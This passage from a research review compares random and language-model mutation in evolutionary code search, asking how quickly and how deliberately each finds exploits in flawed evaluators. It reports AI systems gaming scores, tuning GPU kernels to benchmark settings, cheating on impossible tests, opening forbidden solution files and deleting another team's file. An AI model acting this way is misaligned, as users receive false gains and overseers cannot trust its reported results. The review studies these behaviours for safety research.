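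The experiment doesn't show how long random mutation would have needed to succeed. Random mutation had no successes in 100,000 tries with five bugs, so its chance of success per try is probably below 1 in 33,000 and could be far lower. Such a small function is quick to evaluate, and at a millisecond each, ten million tries would take less than three hours.

Lehman and colleagues helped both kinds of mutation. They restricted random mutation to swapping one node of the program tree for another, which was all that the repairs required, and tuned its rate by hand. They gave the model a prompt that included the message "Fixed bugs." and a comment stating what the function should return. Such a prompt is reasonable for a repair, because a user who wants one will say so. But nobody writes a comment describing the flaw in an evaluator, so a model looking for an exploit has to work out the flaw or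 find it by chance. The experiment is good evidence that language models can make several matching edits at once, but weaker evidence that they quickly find exploits that need such edits.

A model can also lose time by repeating proposals, as GPT-3.5 did on JCodec in the comparison by Brownlee and colleagues. A duplicate of a failed proposal takes as much time as a new one and brings the search no closer to an exploit.

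### The schedule with three transactions

Oved and colleagues provide the best data on how often language-model mutation finds an exploit and how many tokens that takes. They compared three search strategies, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks. They ran each strategy 40 times on each task, for a total of 600 runs of 200 iterations each, and logged the tokens used in every model call.

The partial-schedule exploit appeared in the transaction-scheduling task, which has three workloads of 100 transactions each. The score is 1,000,000 divided by one more than the total time the schedule takes. *Evolution or Illusion?*, a companion paper by the same team, explains that the evaluator accepted incomplete schedules because it checked only that the program's list was a permutation of the transactions in that list. A list containing one transaction always passes this check. The best complete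 schedule took 227 units of time and scored 4,386. A program that placed one transaction per workload (3 of the 300) took 46 units and scored 21,277.

Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this program. OpenEvolve's best program was a milder version that dropped about 45 transactions from one workload and scored 4,973. All of EvoX's winning programs placed every transaction. In total, three of the 120 runs produced exploits.

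Oved and colleagues write that AdaEvolve found the exploit "early and cheaply", but they don't give the iteration. *Evolution or Illusion?* reports that AdaEvolve's best result on this task needed only 40 iterations per run, so at least one of the two runs must have found the exploit by then. At about 32,500 tokens per proposal, that run had used at most 1.3 million tokens when it found the exploit.

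But this counts only the tokens used by a run that succeeded. The 120 runs on this task together used about 820 million tokens, or 274 million per exploit, which is far more than the successful run used.

Copies of the exploit used up budget too. In the worst run, more than a third of all candidates got its score.

Blind mutation might have found this exploit quickly too. Dropping a transaction often shortens the schedule, so the score can rise in steps, as it does in the easy version of the three-edit example. An operator that deletes statements at random might need only a few thousand tries, and evaluating a schedule is much faster than writing a new program. But nobody has tried this, and no published experiment has compared how quickly the two kinds of mutation find exploits in the same flawed evaluator.

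#### Flaws in the other evaluators

Oved and colleagues also checked the winners on the other four tasks. The goal in PRISM is to distribute requests among servers that run language models, and in Cloudcast it is to find a cheap plan for copying data between cloud regions. The other two are geometry problems. The last column of the table gives an estimate of each rate, calculated in the same way as the earlier figure of 1 in 8,000 for the partial schedule.

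| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this | Rough rate per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Serving only 2% of the requests | 22 of 120 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Transaction scheduling | Placing as few as 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Cloudcast | Sending none of the data | 2 of 113 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Cloudcast | Understating the price of the transfer | 2 of 113 | 1 in 11,000 |
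| Circle packing and Heilbronn triangles | Nothing improper | 0 of 240 | Probably below 1 in 16,000 |

The estimated rates differ by a factor of more than ten, even though the model and the strategies were the same throughout. The evaluators for the two geometry problems check the output themselves, for example by rejecting any point outside the triangle, and no exploit won on either problem. How soon a search finds an exploit therefore depends heavily on the evaluator. If blind mutation and a language model were tested with different evaluators, the comparison would mostly measure the difference between the evaluators.

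The exploit that turns up also depends on the model. With GPT-5 mini, a Cloudcast program could lower its reported cost by supplying its own prices for the network connections. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a different exploit on the same task with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The program searched the chain of functions that had called it for names containing "sim", "eval" or "runner", then tried to use those functions to score several plans itself and return the best one. The two exploits have little in common except the task, so the time a model takes to find one exploit is a poor guide to how soon it will find any exploit.

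### Whether fresh samples find the same exploits

A search with a language model could be fast because of the model's knowledge, selection, or both. Researchers can separate the two by asking the model for thousands of fresh programs without showing it any parents or scores. This is often called random sampling, but it differs from blind mutation because the model uses the task description and its training to write code that is likely to fit the task.

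Oved and colleagues drew 8,000 fresh programs for each task. They don't report whether any used the partial schedule, but their figures imply that none used the extreme version, which places a single transaction per workload. Before the audit, AdaEvolve's best score was 21,277, which was 5.06 times the best score among the sampled programs. The best sample therefore scored about 4,200, less than the best complete schedule. If even one sample had used the extreme version, the ratio would have been much lower. A sample that dropped only a few transactions could still have had an ordinary score.

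8,000 fresh samples are too few to show that the exploit needed evolution. At the evolutionary rate of roughly 1 in 8,000, that many samples would miss the exploit 37% of the time. The evidence is even weaker when measured in tokens. A fresh sample on this task uses only about 4,800 tokens, because the prompt contains no earlier programs, so the whole batch used about 38 million. Evolution used 274 million per exploit. If sampling were as efficient per token as evolution, the batch would still have missed the exploit about 87% of the time.

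Sampling does surprisingly well at finding genuine solutions. In their 2025 workshop paper, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Tang and colleagues tested sampling on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. It matched AlphaEvolve on two and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In the fuller 2026 version, which gave each method $20 per problem, sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on only four of the nine. A variant that showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs, without favouring the best, did so on six.

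Sampling was also much faster, taking one to three hours per problem compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because no program has to wait for another to finish. If the same holds for exploits, a language model may find them sooner without evolution when it can write them in a single attempt. Selection would matter more for exploits that the model has to build up over several programs.

The prompt also affects the speed. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times on a circle-packing problem with a prompt full of expert hints, and all three runs reached the best known result for that system. With a minimal prompt, only one run in three did. A hint about how the evaluator works could presumably help runs find an exploit sooner, so a waiting time measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

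Sometimes only the number of candidates matters. In another experiment, Gideoni and colleagues searched for scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model several times to answer a maths question. They scored each scaffold on a small and noisy set of questions. The winning scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10% on new questions, both with fresh samples and with evolution. A hand-written scaffold that took a majority vote lost only about 5%, so harder questions probably don't explain the whole drop. Picking the best of about 50 noisy scores favours lucky scaffolds, however they were written. Blind mutation would benefit from the same luck, and would benefit more if it made more tries.

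### Early and late discoveries

Language-model mutation can produce exploits within a few proposals. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) describes a (1+1) search of about ten rounds in which an exploit appeared in the fourth. But exploits can also appear very late, as in the search for rules on what a language model should drop from its working memory.

In that search, each candidate scored the stored tokens and was supposed to keep only the best k. The last line of the selection function sorted the tokens so that the best k came at the end, and `[-k:]` then cut off the rest. Without those few characters, the function returned every token, so the "compressed" memory was the full memory and scored 95.6, the same as with no compression.

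Two of four runs of 500 iterations ended with this exploit. A later run of 1,500 iterations took much longer to reach it. By iteration 1,073, the search had found a good genuine rule that scored 90.7. At iteration 1,264, a program without the `[-k:]` replaced it as the best, and the search did not keep the genuine rule. Stopping the run after 1,100 iterations would have given a real improvement and no sign of the gap in the evaluator.

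This exploit needs only one deletion, so a blind operator could have found it easily. If the program had 300 removable pieces and the operator deleted one at random per proposal, it would take 300 proposals on average to delete the right one. A competent programmer would hardly ever delete the `[-k:]`, and a model trained on programmers' work will usually keep it. The model in the late run was small and had its reasoning switched off. A stronger model might have taken longer to make this edit, or it might have predicted the edit's effect on the score and made it immediately.

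The instructions may have caused part of the delay. In the late run, the selection function lay outside the part of the file the model was meant to edit. Comments in the file marked the boundary, but OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't mention it and the software didn't enforce it. The team recommends rejecting any edit outside the markers. That would have blocked this route to the exploit for either kind of mutation.

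### Stronger models and coding agents

Ishibashi and colleagues found that a stronger model produced exploits at a higher rate. Their system, Vesper, replaces the usual single request to a model with a coding agent, which can read files, run programs and fix its own errors before it submits a candidate. The task was to place 26 circles in a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. They ran each set-up twice, with a budget of 40 million tokens per run.

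After each evaluation, a second agent inspected the program and flagged it if it seemed to exploit the evaluator. With gpt-5.2-codex as the main model, the second agent flagged 7.8% of programs on average, or 16.6% when the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. With the weaker gpt-5.1-codex-mini, it flagged none. For the first set-up, the results table lists 26 flagged programs out of 338, but the text gives 29 out of 352 (8.2%).

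Without the database, the stronger model produced one flagged program per 1.5 million tokens, which cost about $15 and took about 46 minutes. With the database, it produced one per 435,000 tokens, which cost about $4 and took about nine minutes. Access to earlier attempts may have made exploits easier to find, but two runs per set-up are too few to be sure.

Fewer chances are unlikely to explain the weaker model's zero. It wrote only 87 to 101 programs per run, but if 7.8% of them had been exploits, each run would have contained seven or eight. A more serious problem is that gpt-5.1-codex-mini also flagged the exploits. It may have missed some, including its own, and flagged some legitimate programs. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report having people check its judgements.

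The runs without flagging offer an independent check, because some scores are geometrically impossible. The circles' total area cannot exceed 1, so the sum of their radii cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88.

| System and main model | Programs per run | Best raw score without flagging |
|---|---|---|
| Vesper, gpt-5.2-codex | 452 to 742 | More than 10 billion |
| Vesper, gpt-5.1-codex-mini | 90 to 110 | 2.636 |
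| OpenEvolve, gpt-5.2-codex | 1,510 | 2.541 |

The stronger model's agents clearly exploited the evaluator and the weaker model's agents produced no impossible scores, which agrees with the flagging. But the last row complicates the conclusion that stronger models are more prone to exploits. OpenEvolve used the same strong model and wrote at least twice as many programs per run, but produced no impossible scores. OpenEvolve asks the model for code in one request and gives it no access to files, while Vesper's agents work in a folder that also contains the evaluation code.

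The freedom to explore and test may therefore matter as much as the model's strength. An agent can test several ideas against the evaluator before it submits one program, so a single proposal may involve many evaluations. Vesper used about 90,000 tokens per program in the comparable set-up, and OpenEvolve used about 26,500. An agent like this will look much faster than blind mutation at finding exploits when measured per proposal, partly because that count leaves out the tests it ran before submitting.

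## Whether language-model mutation aims at exploits

A mutation operator can find exploits quickly without aiming at them. "Aiming" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence. Proposals are *directed* at a flaw if information about the flaw makes the operator more likely to exploit it. Aiming is *declared* if a model writes that it is tuning a program to the test, and *knowing* if the model understands that the result is not what the user wanted.

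A model can do one of these without the others. It might drift towards a flaw mentioned in its prompt without saying so, or say that it is tuning for a benchmark and believe, perhaps correctly, that the user wants that. Even the AlphaEvolve list with a false length doesn't show whether the model thought it was cheating, though such a list is hard to write by accident.

By definition, blind mutation isn't directed, and a random operator has no beliefs and writes no explanations.

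### Selection can imitate aim

A blind search can produce programs that look deliberately aimed at an exploit. Suppose a program has one branch for small inputs and another for large ones, and the evaluator tests only small inputs. A blind operator edits both branches equally often. Selection keeps edits that speed up the small-input branch, but it doesn't remove edits that break the other branch, because they don't change the score.

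Under the lenient rule, which accepts ties, this damage builds up. If 1% of accepted edits break the large-input branch and nothing repairs it, the chance that it still works after 200 accepted edits is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Under the strict rule, a child that breaks the large-input branch is accepted only if it also speeds up the small-input branch. Under either rule, the search can end with one branch optimized for the test and the other broken, much like a program someone might write to cheat the test.

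### Gallego's experiment with GPU kernels

Gallego looked for this pattern in programs written by language models. The experiment tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on 22 GPU-kernel tasks for Apple computers, 12 from cryptography and 10 from scientific computing. Each search was a (1+1) loop, usually of 10 to 15 rounds. In each round the model received the task description, the incumbent, its own previous attempt and detailed results.

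Each task was scored on three settings, such as three problem sizes. The score was the geometric mean of the kernel's speeds on these settings, as fractions of the hardware's maximum, but a wrong output on any of them made the score zero. Gallego ran a held-out test on a fourth setting once after each search. The prompt included the scoring rule and a requirement that kernels work for any setting. It contained no instruction to game the score and no rule against favouring the tested settings.

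Of the 65 completed searches, 53 produced a kernel at least 5% faster than the original on the tested settings. On the held-out setting, 16 of these 53 kernels (30%) gave wrong answers or failed to beat the original by 5%.

| Cause of failure | Kernels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the tested settings and slow elsewhere | 9 | A Fourier-transform kernel ran at 2.95 times the original speed on the tested sizes and 0.23 times on a larger one |
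| Wrong answers in untested code | 2 | A cryptographic kernel contained a constant that was off by 5 |
| Overfitted to the kind of data tested | 3 | A kernel relied on evenly spread data and lost its advantage when the data clustered |
| Harmless | 2 | Memory speed already limited both the old and the new kernel at the held-out size |

The nine tuned kernels are specification gaming, because the user wanted kernels that were fast in general. Gallego also treats the two with wrong answers as gamed, for a total of 11 of 53, or 21%. That label fits the statistics kernel that Opus compiled for only 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. The kernel sent every other case to the 32-dimension version and gave wrong answers at 24. The wrong constant in the other kernel looks more like an ordinary bug. It was in code that never ran during the search, so it added nothing to the score, and GPT-5.5 got the same constant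 right.

The damage also varied. Seven of the nine tuned kernels ran at between 0.88 and 1.01 times the original speed on the held-out setting, so the user lost the promised gain but not much else. Small differences are hard to interpret. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026), an earlier paper on the ten scientific tasks, reports that held-out speeds can shift by tens of percentage points between sessions as the chip's temperature and cache contents change. Comparing both kernels within one session reduces the effect of these shifts, and the shifts can't explain why a gain of 8.14 times disappears completely.

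The language model Claude Fable 5 did the grading, and Gallego reviewed it. A second model that hadn't seen the grades agreed on 15 of 21 cases, including some that had passed the held-out test. Most disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether a small slowdown was overfitting or noise. The experiment had no blind mutation operator, so it doesn't show whether random edits would have produced similar kernels.

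### What the models wrote about their kernels

Some of the models' tuning to the tested settings was explicit. The kernel with the 8.14-times speedup performed one step of a cryptographic proof, and all three tested settings had a parameter d equal to 2. In the fourth round, Opus added a fast branch for d = 2 and described it as "the benchmark case". The held-out setting had d = 3, so the kernel used a slow general branch and ran at 0.90 times the original speed. GPT-5.5 similarly justified a shortcut for one grid size by stating that "the benchmark sizes are already known".

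These remarks show that the models were tuning to the test, but not that they thought this was wrong. Programmers often write a fast path for the most common case and a slower one for everything else, and a model that assumed the tested settings were the common case would write the same branch.

One of the worst failures, on another task, came with no such remark. Opus sped up a multiplication routine by giving each GPU thread a small lookup table. In the tested mode, the kernel used the routine three times per thread and ran at 2.10 times the original speed. In the held-out "tower" mode, it used the routine 15 times per thread, ran out of fast storage, and ran at 0.34 times the original speed. Opus never mentioned the tower mode in its reasoning over all ten rounds, and the new kernel had no branch that checked the mode. Selection would produce the same result from an operator with no aim,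 because nothing in the feedback penalised the change.

Gallego reran both searches once. The new d = 2 search again ended at about 0.89 times the original speed on the held-out setting, but this time the kernel didn't check d. Opus had sped up the arithmetic for the tested number system and left the other system's arithmetic unchanged. In the multiplication task, none of the ten new candidates beat the original. The first failure therefore didn't require a declared aim, and the second depended partly on luck.

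### Removing the held-out setting from the prompt

Gallego was able to test whether proposals are directed because three of the cryptographic task descriptions had mistakenly named the held-out setting. One specified that the held-out test would use the hash function SHAKE128, and Gemini's winning kernel had a separate branch for exactly that function's parameters. Four kernels of this kind passed the held-out test in the main experiment, so they count among the successes, not the 16 failures.

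Gallego then ran the three tasks again with all three models, once with the original descriptions and once with the held-out setting removed from them. With the original descriptions, four of the nine winning kernels had a special branch for the held-out setting. All four branches disappeared when the setting was removed. One new branch appeared in a different search, where GPT-5.5 evidently used a standard hash width from its training. GPT-5.5 tuned the code for every width, and the kernel was fast on all of them.

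Nine pairs of searches is a small sample, but selection can't explain the result. The held-out setting contributed nothing to the score during the search, so a branch for it gave a program no advantage. The models wrote the branches because the prompt mentioned the setting. Blind mutation would have produced them equally often in both conditions.

This is good evidence that language-model mutation can be directed, but not that the models meant harm, since a conscientious programmer might also add a branch for a case the task description mentions. The experiment never hid the *tested* settings, so it does not show whether the nine tuned kernels in the table were directed in this sense.

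The leak didn't help the kernels overall. Seven of nine passed the held-out test with it, and eight of nine passed without it. Gallego attributes one kernel's slowdown, from 2.31 to 0.68 times the original speed, to redacting the leak. But on the same task, the other two models' kernels failed with the leak and passed without it, so variation between runs may explain much of the difference.

In a much larger experiment, a record of an earlier exploit made agents far more likely to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, and told them not to tailor their code to the tests. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 4% of agents cheated when the record contained only honest work, compared with 94% when it contained a cheat marked as accepted.

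Something similar could happen in an evolutionary search, where an exploit that survives selection can appear in later prompts with an excellent score beside it. Showing exploits as bad examples might not be safe either. In another of Vaid's experiments, a reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats still cheated. The agents were probably influenced both by the working method in the record and by the sign of approval.

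### A limit on score inflation for every operator

Gallego also proves a limit that holds however the operator chooses its proposals. Suppose the evaluator uses N test cases drawn at random from all the cases the user cares about. A program's *measured* score is its average over the N cases, and its *true* score is its expected score on a new one. Let B be the gap between the best and worst possible scores on a case, and k the number of bits of feedback the search receives during the run. With probability at least 1 − β, no program in the run has a measured score that exceeds its true score by more than

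r = B × √( [(k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)] / 2N ).

The proof fixes the operator's random choices before the test cases are drawn. Each proposal then depends only on the feedback so far, so k bits of feedback allow at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ different programs, including the starting one. For any single program chosen before the draw, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error greater than r to β/2ᵏ⁺¹. Summing over all the programs, the chance that any of them has an error greater than r is at most β.

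This argument doesn't depend on what the mutation operator understands or intends, so the same limit applies to random edits and to a language model trying to cheat, provided they receive the same amount of feedback.

Language models usually don't aim at exploits when they mutate programs. A blind (1+1) loop uses one bit per round, namely whether the child beat its parent. By Gallego's count, the language models received three 64-bit speeds per round, or 1,920 bits in ten rounds. A blind search would need 1,920 rounds to use as much, but blind searches often run far longer. The table gives the number of test cases needed for 95% confidence that no score is inflated by more than a tenth of B.

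| Search | Bits of feedback | Test cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds, one bit each | 10 | about 530 |
| Ten rounds, three full speeds each | 1,920 | about 67,000 |
| A million blind rounds, one bit each | 1,000,000 | about 35 million |

Gallego's tasks had three test cases each, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about their scores. The theorem also gives only an upper limit, and a blind search that mostly produces useless programs may stay far below it.

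A second theorem shows that one bit per round is enough to inflate a score if programs can recognise which kind of case they are running on. The proposer puts the kinds of case into pairs. For each pair, it asks whether a program that gains as much on one kind as it loses on the other beats a neutral program. The answer shows which kind is more common in the test set, and the final program favours the more common kind in every pair. With 48 test cases of 12 kinds, six questions can raise the measured score by at least 3 points out of 100 on average, and raised it by about 14 in Gallego's simulation, while the true score stays the same.

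That procedure is a deliberate attack, but selection could produce much the same result with a blind operator. A random edit that improves performance on common test cases and worsens it on rare ones raises the score, so it survives. Gallego mentions another study in which a small evolution strategy, a type of method that usually changes numbers at random, gamed its evaluator in this way.

Knowledge helps an operator guess the held-out setting. Cryptographic standards use only a few moduli, such as 3,329 and 8,380,417. A language model can list them from memory and write a branch for each, while a random operator would have to find them by chance. If the held-out setting is instead one of 100,000 equally likely sizes, neither operator can write branches for enough of them to gain much. Gallego proves this for programs that branch on individual settings. Programs that favour a range of sizes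 can still inflate their scores.

All these theorems concern inflation that fresh test cases would reveal. A sorting program that returns an empty list gets a perfect score on every list, so its measured and true scores are equal. The limit on r therefore does not protect against a flaw in the scoring rule.

### Whether models know they are gaming

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills on tasks with rules about what they could attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis tried to break the rules at least some of the time. The models often didn't mention this in their reasoning. When asked afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and AISI acknowledges that some had misunderstood the rules. But in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating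 and then took it anyway. This is about the clearest evidence available that a model knew it was cheating, though its written reasoning can omit what actually drove its behaviour.

Most cases are less clear. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder with the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 programming tasks and automatically recorded every time an agent opened those files. Gemini 3.1 Pro, after a general warning about exploits, considered whether using the solution was legitimate, decided that it was, and used it. GLM-5.2, under an instruction not to read the folder's contents, had already run the scripts inside it and reasoned that this did not count as reading them. Claude Opus 5, which had received no warning, also used the files, but it was the only one of the three to let the user decide whether that mattered. It disclosed in its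 final report that it had read the reference solution and offered to start again without it.

These were agents working on a task, not mutation operators inside a search. There is very little evidence that mutation operators know whether the user would accept an exploit. Gallego's prompt asked the models to include an explanation of under 150 words with each kernel, but the quoted remarks are about speed, not about what the user would accept.

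### Telling a model what the user wants

Unlike a random mutation operator, a language model that understands the user's intent can decline to exploit a flaw. To prevent some exploits, a designer could, for example, stop the random operator from deleting code, but this would also block deletions that improve the program.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how much the wording of the instructions affects cheating. They altered the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the task description, so a program could pass only by cheating. The loosest prompt asked the model to follow the description and pass all the tests. The strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, and not to tailor its code to the tests. Both prompts forbade changing the tests. Vaid later used the same problems.

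On short programming problems, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1% with the strictest. The rate for o3, an older OpenAI model, fell from over 85% to 33%. The effect was much weaker on larger software projects, where a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Letting GPT-5 hand the task back to a human lowered its rate on these projects to 9%, but the same option had little effect on Claude Opus 4.1's rate.

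Roth and colleagues ran a similar comparison with newer models and five levels of instruction. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

| Model | No instruction | "Avoid exploits" | "Avoid an information leak" | "Don't access solutions or tests" | Folder named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
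| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

A vague warning roughly halved how often four of the five models opened the files, and a specific warning nearly stopped them from doing so. Gemini opened the files more often after the vague warning than without it, but with fewer than 90 runs in each condition, that difference could be due to chance. The rates without a warning are hard to interpret as cheating, because a note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid opening them.

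Specific warnings are the least useful kind in evolutionary search, because a user who knows about a flaw can repair the evaluator instead. A general warning better fits the usual case, in which the user doesn't know the flaw, but its effect is unreliable. On a set of machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, *BAITBENCH* (2026) found that a prompt stressing valid results lowered the reward-hacking rate by only about 6 percentage points, from a base above 50%. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that instructions to obey the rules reduced cheating in text games without eliminating it, and that most models cheated more as the games got harder. That is a bad sign for long searches, in which real improvements usually become harder to find.

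Gallego is more pessimistic and concludes that rules in the prompt don't help. One task's rules forbade writing the settings into the kernel as fixed constants. The winning kernel stayed within this rule by reading the setting at run time, then branched on its value. This shows that a model can satisfy a narrow rule and still game the score. But no prompt in the experiment told the models not to favour the tested settings, so it doesn't show what a plain statement of the user's intent would have done.

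### How much restraint a search needs

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, tests 20 models on ordinary agent tasks and reports the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The three Gemini models all come from Google, so the rate can differ greatly even among one developer's models.

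The tracker tests agents rather than mutation operators, and its definition of cheating is broader than specification gaming. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. We therefore can't infer from the rates how often each model would propose an exploit in an evolutionary search.

An exploit rate that looks excellent for an agent doing one task at a time could still let most searches end in an exploit, just as a small percentage of fake GPU kernels could supply many of the winners. Suppose an operator exploits the evaluator in 0.8% of its proposals, independently. Over 200 proposals, the chance of at least one exploit is 1 − 0.992²⁰⁰, or about 80%. To keep that chance below 5%, the operator would have to propose exploits less than once in about 3,900 tries.

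Unlike a random operator, a language model can also report the flaw. In all 84 cases where Vaid showed Claude Opus 5.5 a teammate's accepted cheat, the model declined to copy it and reported the faulty test. One such report could be more useful than many refusals, since the user could repair the evaluator before any other proposal exploited it. But this works only if somebody reads the report, and a search loop that keeps only the code from each response would discard it.

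## Which exploits are harder to notice

Every exploit gets past its evaluator, so how easily people notice one depends on what else might reveal it. An exploit can escape notice in four ways:

- Only the evaluator misses it. Anyone who looked at the candidate would see the problem, but nobody looks.
- The code is unreadable, so looking at it doesn't help.
- The code reads as sensible, so a reader finds nothing to object to.
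- The candidate changes the evidence people rely on, or behaves differently under test.

### Exploits that a glance would catch

Blind mutation needed no information about its task to return an empty list, and anyone who saw the output would have known something was wrong. The same is true of the search in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, whose winning programs kept every token instead of the best k. The evaluator used each list without checking its length. The team fixed this with one check that the number of kept tokens equals the budget.

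People overlook such exploits mainly because a search produces far more candidates than anyone will inspect. Blind searches usually produce more candidates than language-model searches, but the user only has to look at the best one. A five-minute check of each run's best candidate and its output would catch many of these exploits in either kind of search.

### Unreadable code

Blind mutation can also produce unreadable code, because nothing in the process favors readability. An evolved neural network, for example, is a set of connection weights with no names or comments to explain them.

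Even a very small candidate can be hard to understand. Lehman and colleagues report that the best networks in the food experiment had almost no connections or internal neurons, yet it took a closer analysis to show that they were only alternating between eating and not eating.

A language model usually writes lines that a programmer can follow, but it may write hundreds of them, as AlphaEvolve does. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a coding agent that rewrites its own code and warn that repeated rewriting could make its logic too complex for people to understand or control. For both kinds of mutation, watching what a candidate does may work better than reading it; Krčah, for example, discovered the fake jumpers by watching them fall over.

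### Code that reads as sensible

A language model should be clearly better than a random mutation operator at writing exploits that look reasonable. It has learned from code that people wrote for other people to read, so it uses meaningful names, follows familiar patterns and adds comments explaining its changes. A random operator would almost never produce a comment that convincingly justified an edit.

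But a blind operator can edit code that already looks sensible. In automatic program repair, people wrote nearly all of the program, and a patch may change only a line or two. *ComPass* (2026), a paper on telling good patches from bad ones, cites a 2015 study by Qi and colleagues, which predates repair by large language models. The study found that most of the patches that passed the tests were wrong. Developers have to do substantial work to inspect such patches by hand, so blind edits can evidently look plausible enough to need careful reading. However, many of these patches are probably ordinary mistakes that the tests missed, not exploits that raised the score by skipping work.

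Deletions are easy to miss. In the program that kept every token, the rest of the function looked normal, so a reader would have had to notice that `[-k:]` was missing. A random deletion would have left the same code.

#### Plausible loopholes in simulated rule systems

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studies exploits written in English instead of code. Its benchmark, SocioHack, has 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 reconstruct real regulations without the amendments that later closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 move the planted loopholes to invented worlds.

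The model being tested reads the rules and the ways to earn points, then writes a plan. It is never told to look for loopholes. A second model identifies the actions in the plan and calculates a score. In the methods that work in rounds, each successful exploit leads to a new rule, or *patch*, meant to block it.

One of the rule systems rewards a traveller for reaching a destination cheaply. The winning plan included buying a ticket to a city beyond the intended destination, getting off at the stopover and taking only hand luggage. The plan exploited nine of the ten loopholes that the real amendments closed, but it reads like ordinary travel advice.

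Liu and colleagues compared four methods, each with 60 attempts per rule system:

- *Repeated sampling* asked for all 60 plans without giving any feedback.
- *Repeated prompting* added the new patches to the prompt after each round.
- *Language-model mutation* had the model combine two earlier plans and mutate the result, and it kept the plans that scored best.
- *Reinforcement learning* trained the model on its scores after each round.

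The table gives the results for the 32 real regulations. Recall is the share of known loopholes that a method found. A language model rated the plans from 1 to 4 on how specific and how feasible they were.

| Method | Recall | Specificity | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 53.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8% | 2.58 | 2.78 |
| Language-model mutation | 53.4% | 2.15 | 1.91 |
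| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 2.59 | 2.80 |

Language-model mutation found more of the loopholes than repeated prompting did, but its plans were much less plausible. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower plausibility to invented institutional details. Using a language model as the mutation operator therefore did not by itself make exploits convincing.

The trained model scored highest for specificity and feasibility on all three sets of rules. Compared with repeated prompting, training raised specificity from 2.12 to 2.42 on the planted loopholes and from 2.63 to 3.00 in the invented worlds. On real regulations, repeated prompting without training did almost as well, possibly because the model already knew enough about real institutions to write believable plans about them. Training also didn't always find more loopholes. In the invented worlds, the trained model's recall was 52.1%,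 compared with 59.5% for language-model mutation and 60.6% for repeated sampling.

None of the four methods used random mutation, so the experiment can't show that informed mutation makes exploits more plausible than blind mutation does. Randomly changing the words of an English plan would presumably produce mostly nonsense, but we can infer little from this about random changes to a program tree, where the mutation operator can guarantee that every child at least runs.

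The ratings are also an imperfect measure of how hard an exploit is to notice. A plan gets a high specificity score for naming the exact rule and the gap in it, which would help an auditor notice the exploit. Feasibility is more relevant, since a plan nobody could carry out is easy to dismiss. The human checks that Liu and colleagues describe cover other parts of the system, such as whether a plan matches a known loophole, on which the judge agreed with people in 93 of 100 cases.

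More direct evidence comes from asking the trained model to review its own loopholes. On average, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. It was reliable when a plan contained explicitly legal or ethical language but tended to miss plans that relied on ambiguous procedures or interactions between institutions. Liu and colleagues also found that existing safeguards did little to prevent the exploits.

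They then extended training from 10 rounds to 100 on five of the real rule systems. Scores mostly peaked early, but later plans often kept an old exploit while sounding more compliant. In the drug-patent and credit-card systems, the plans changed to fit the wording of the patches, many of which banned a visible form of the exploit without removing what made it work. But in four of the five systems, no plan from the final round passed, which suggests that the patches had become hard to satisfy by rewording alone.

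### Digital organisms that stopped replicating under test

The most striking case of apparent concealment comes from blind mutation. Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and compete. An organism that performs certain tasks runs its code faster and therefore replicates faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations when the mutation rate is high. Gains in replication speed would have confused the results, so he tried to prevent them.

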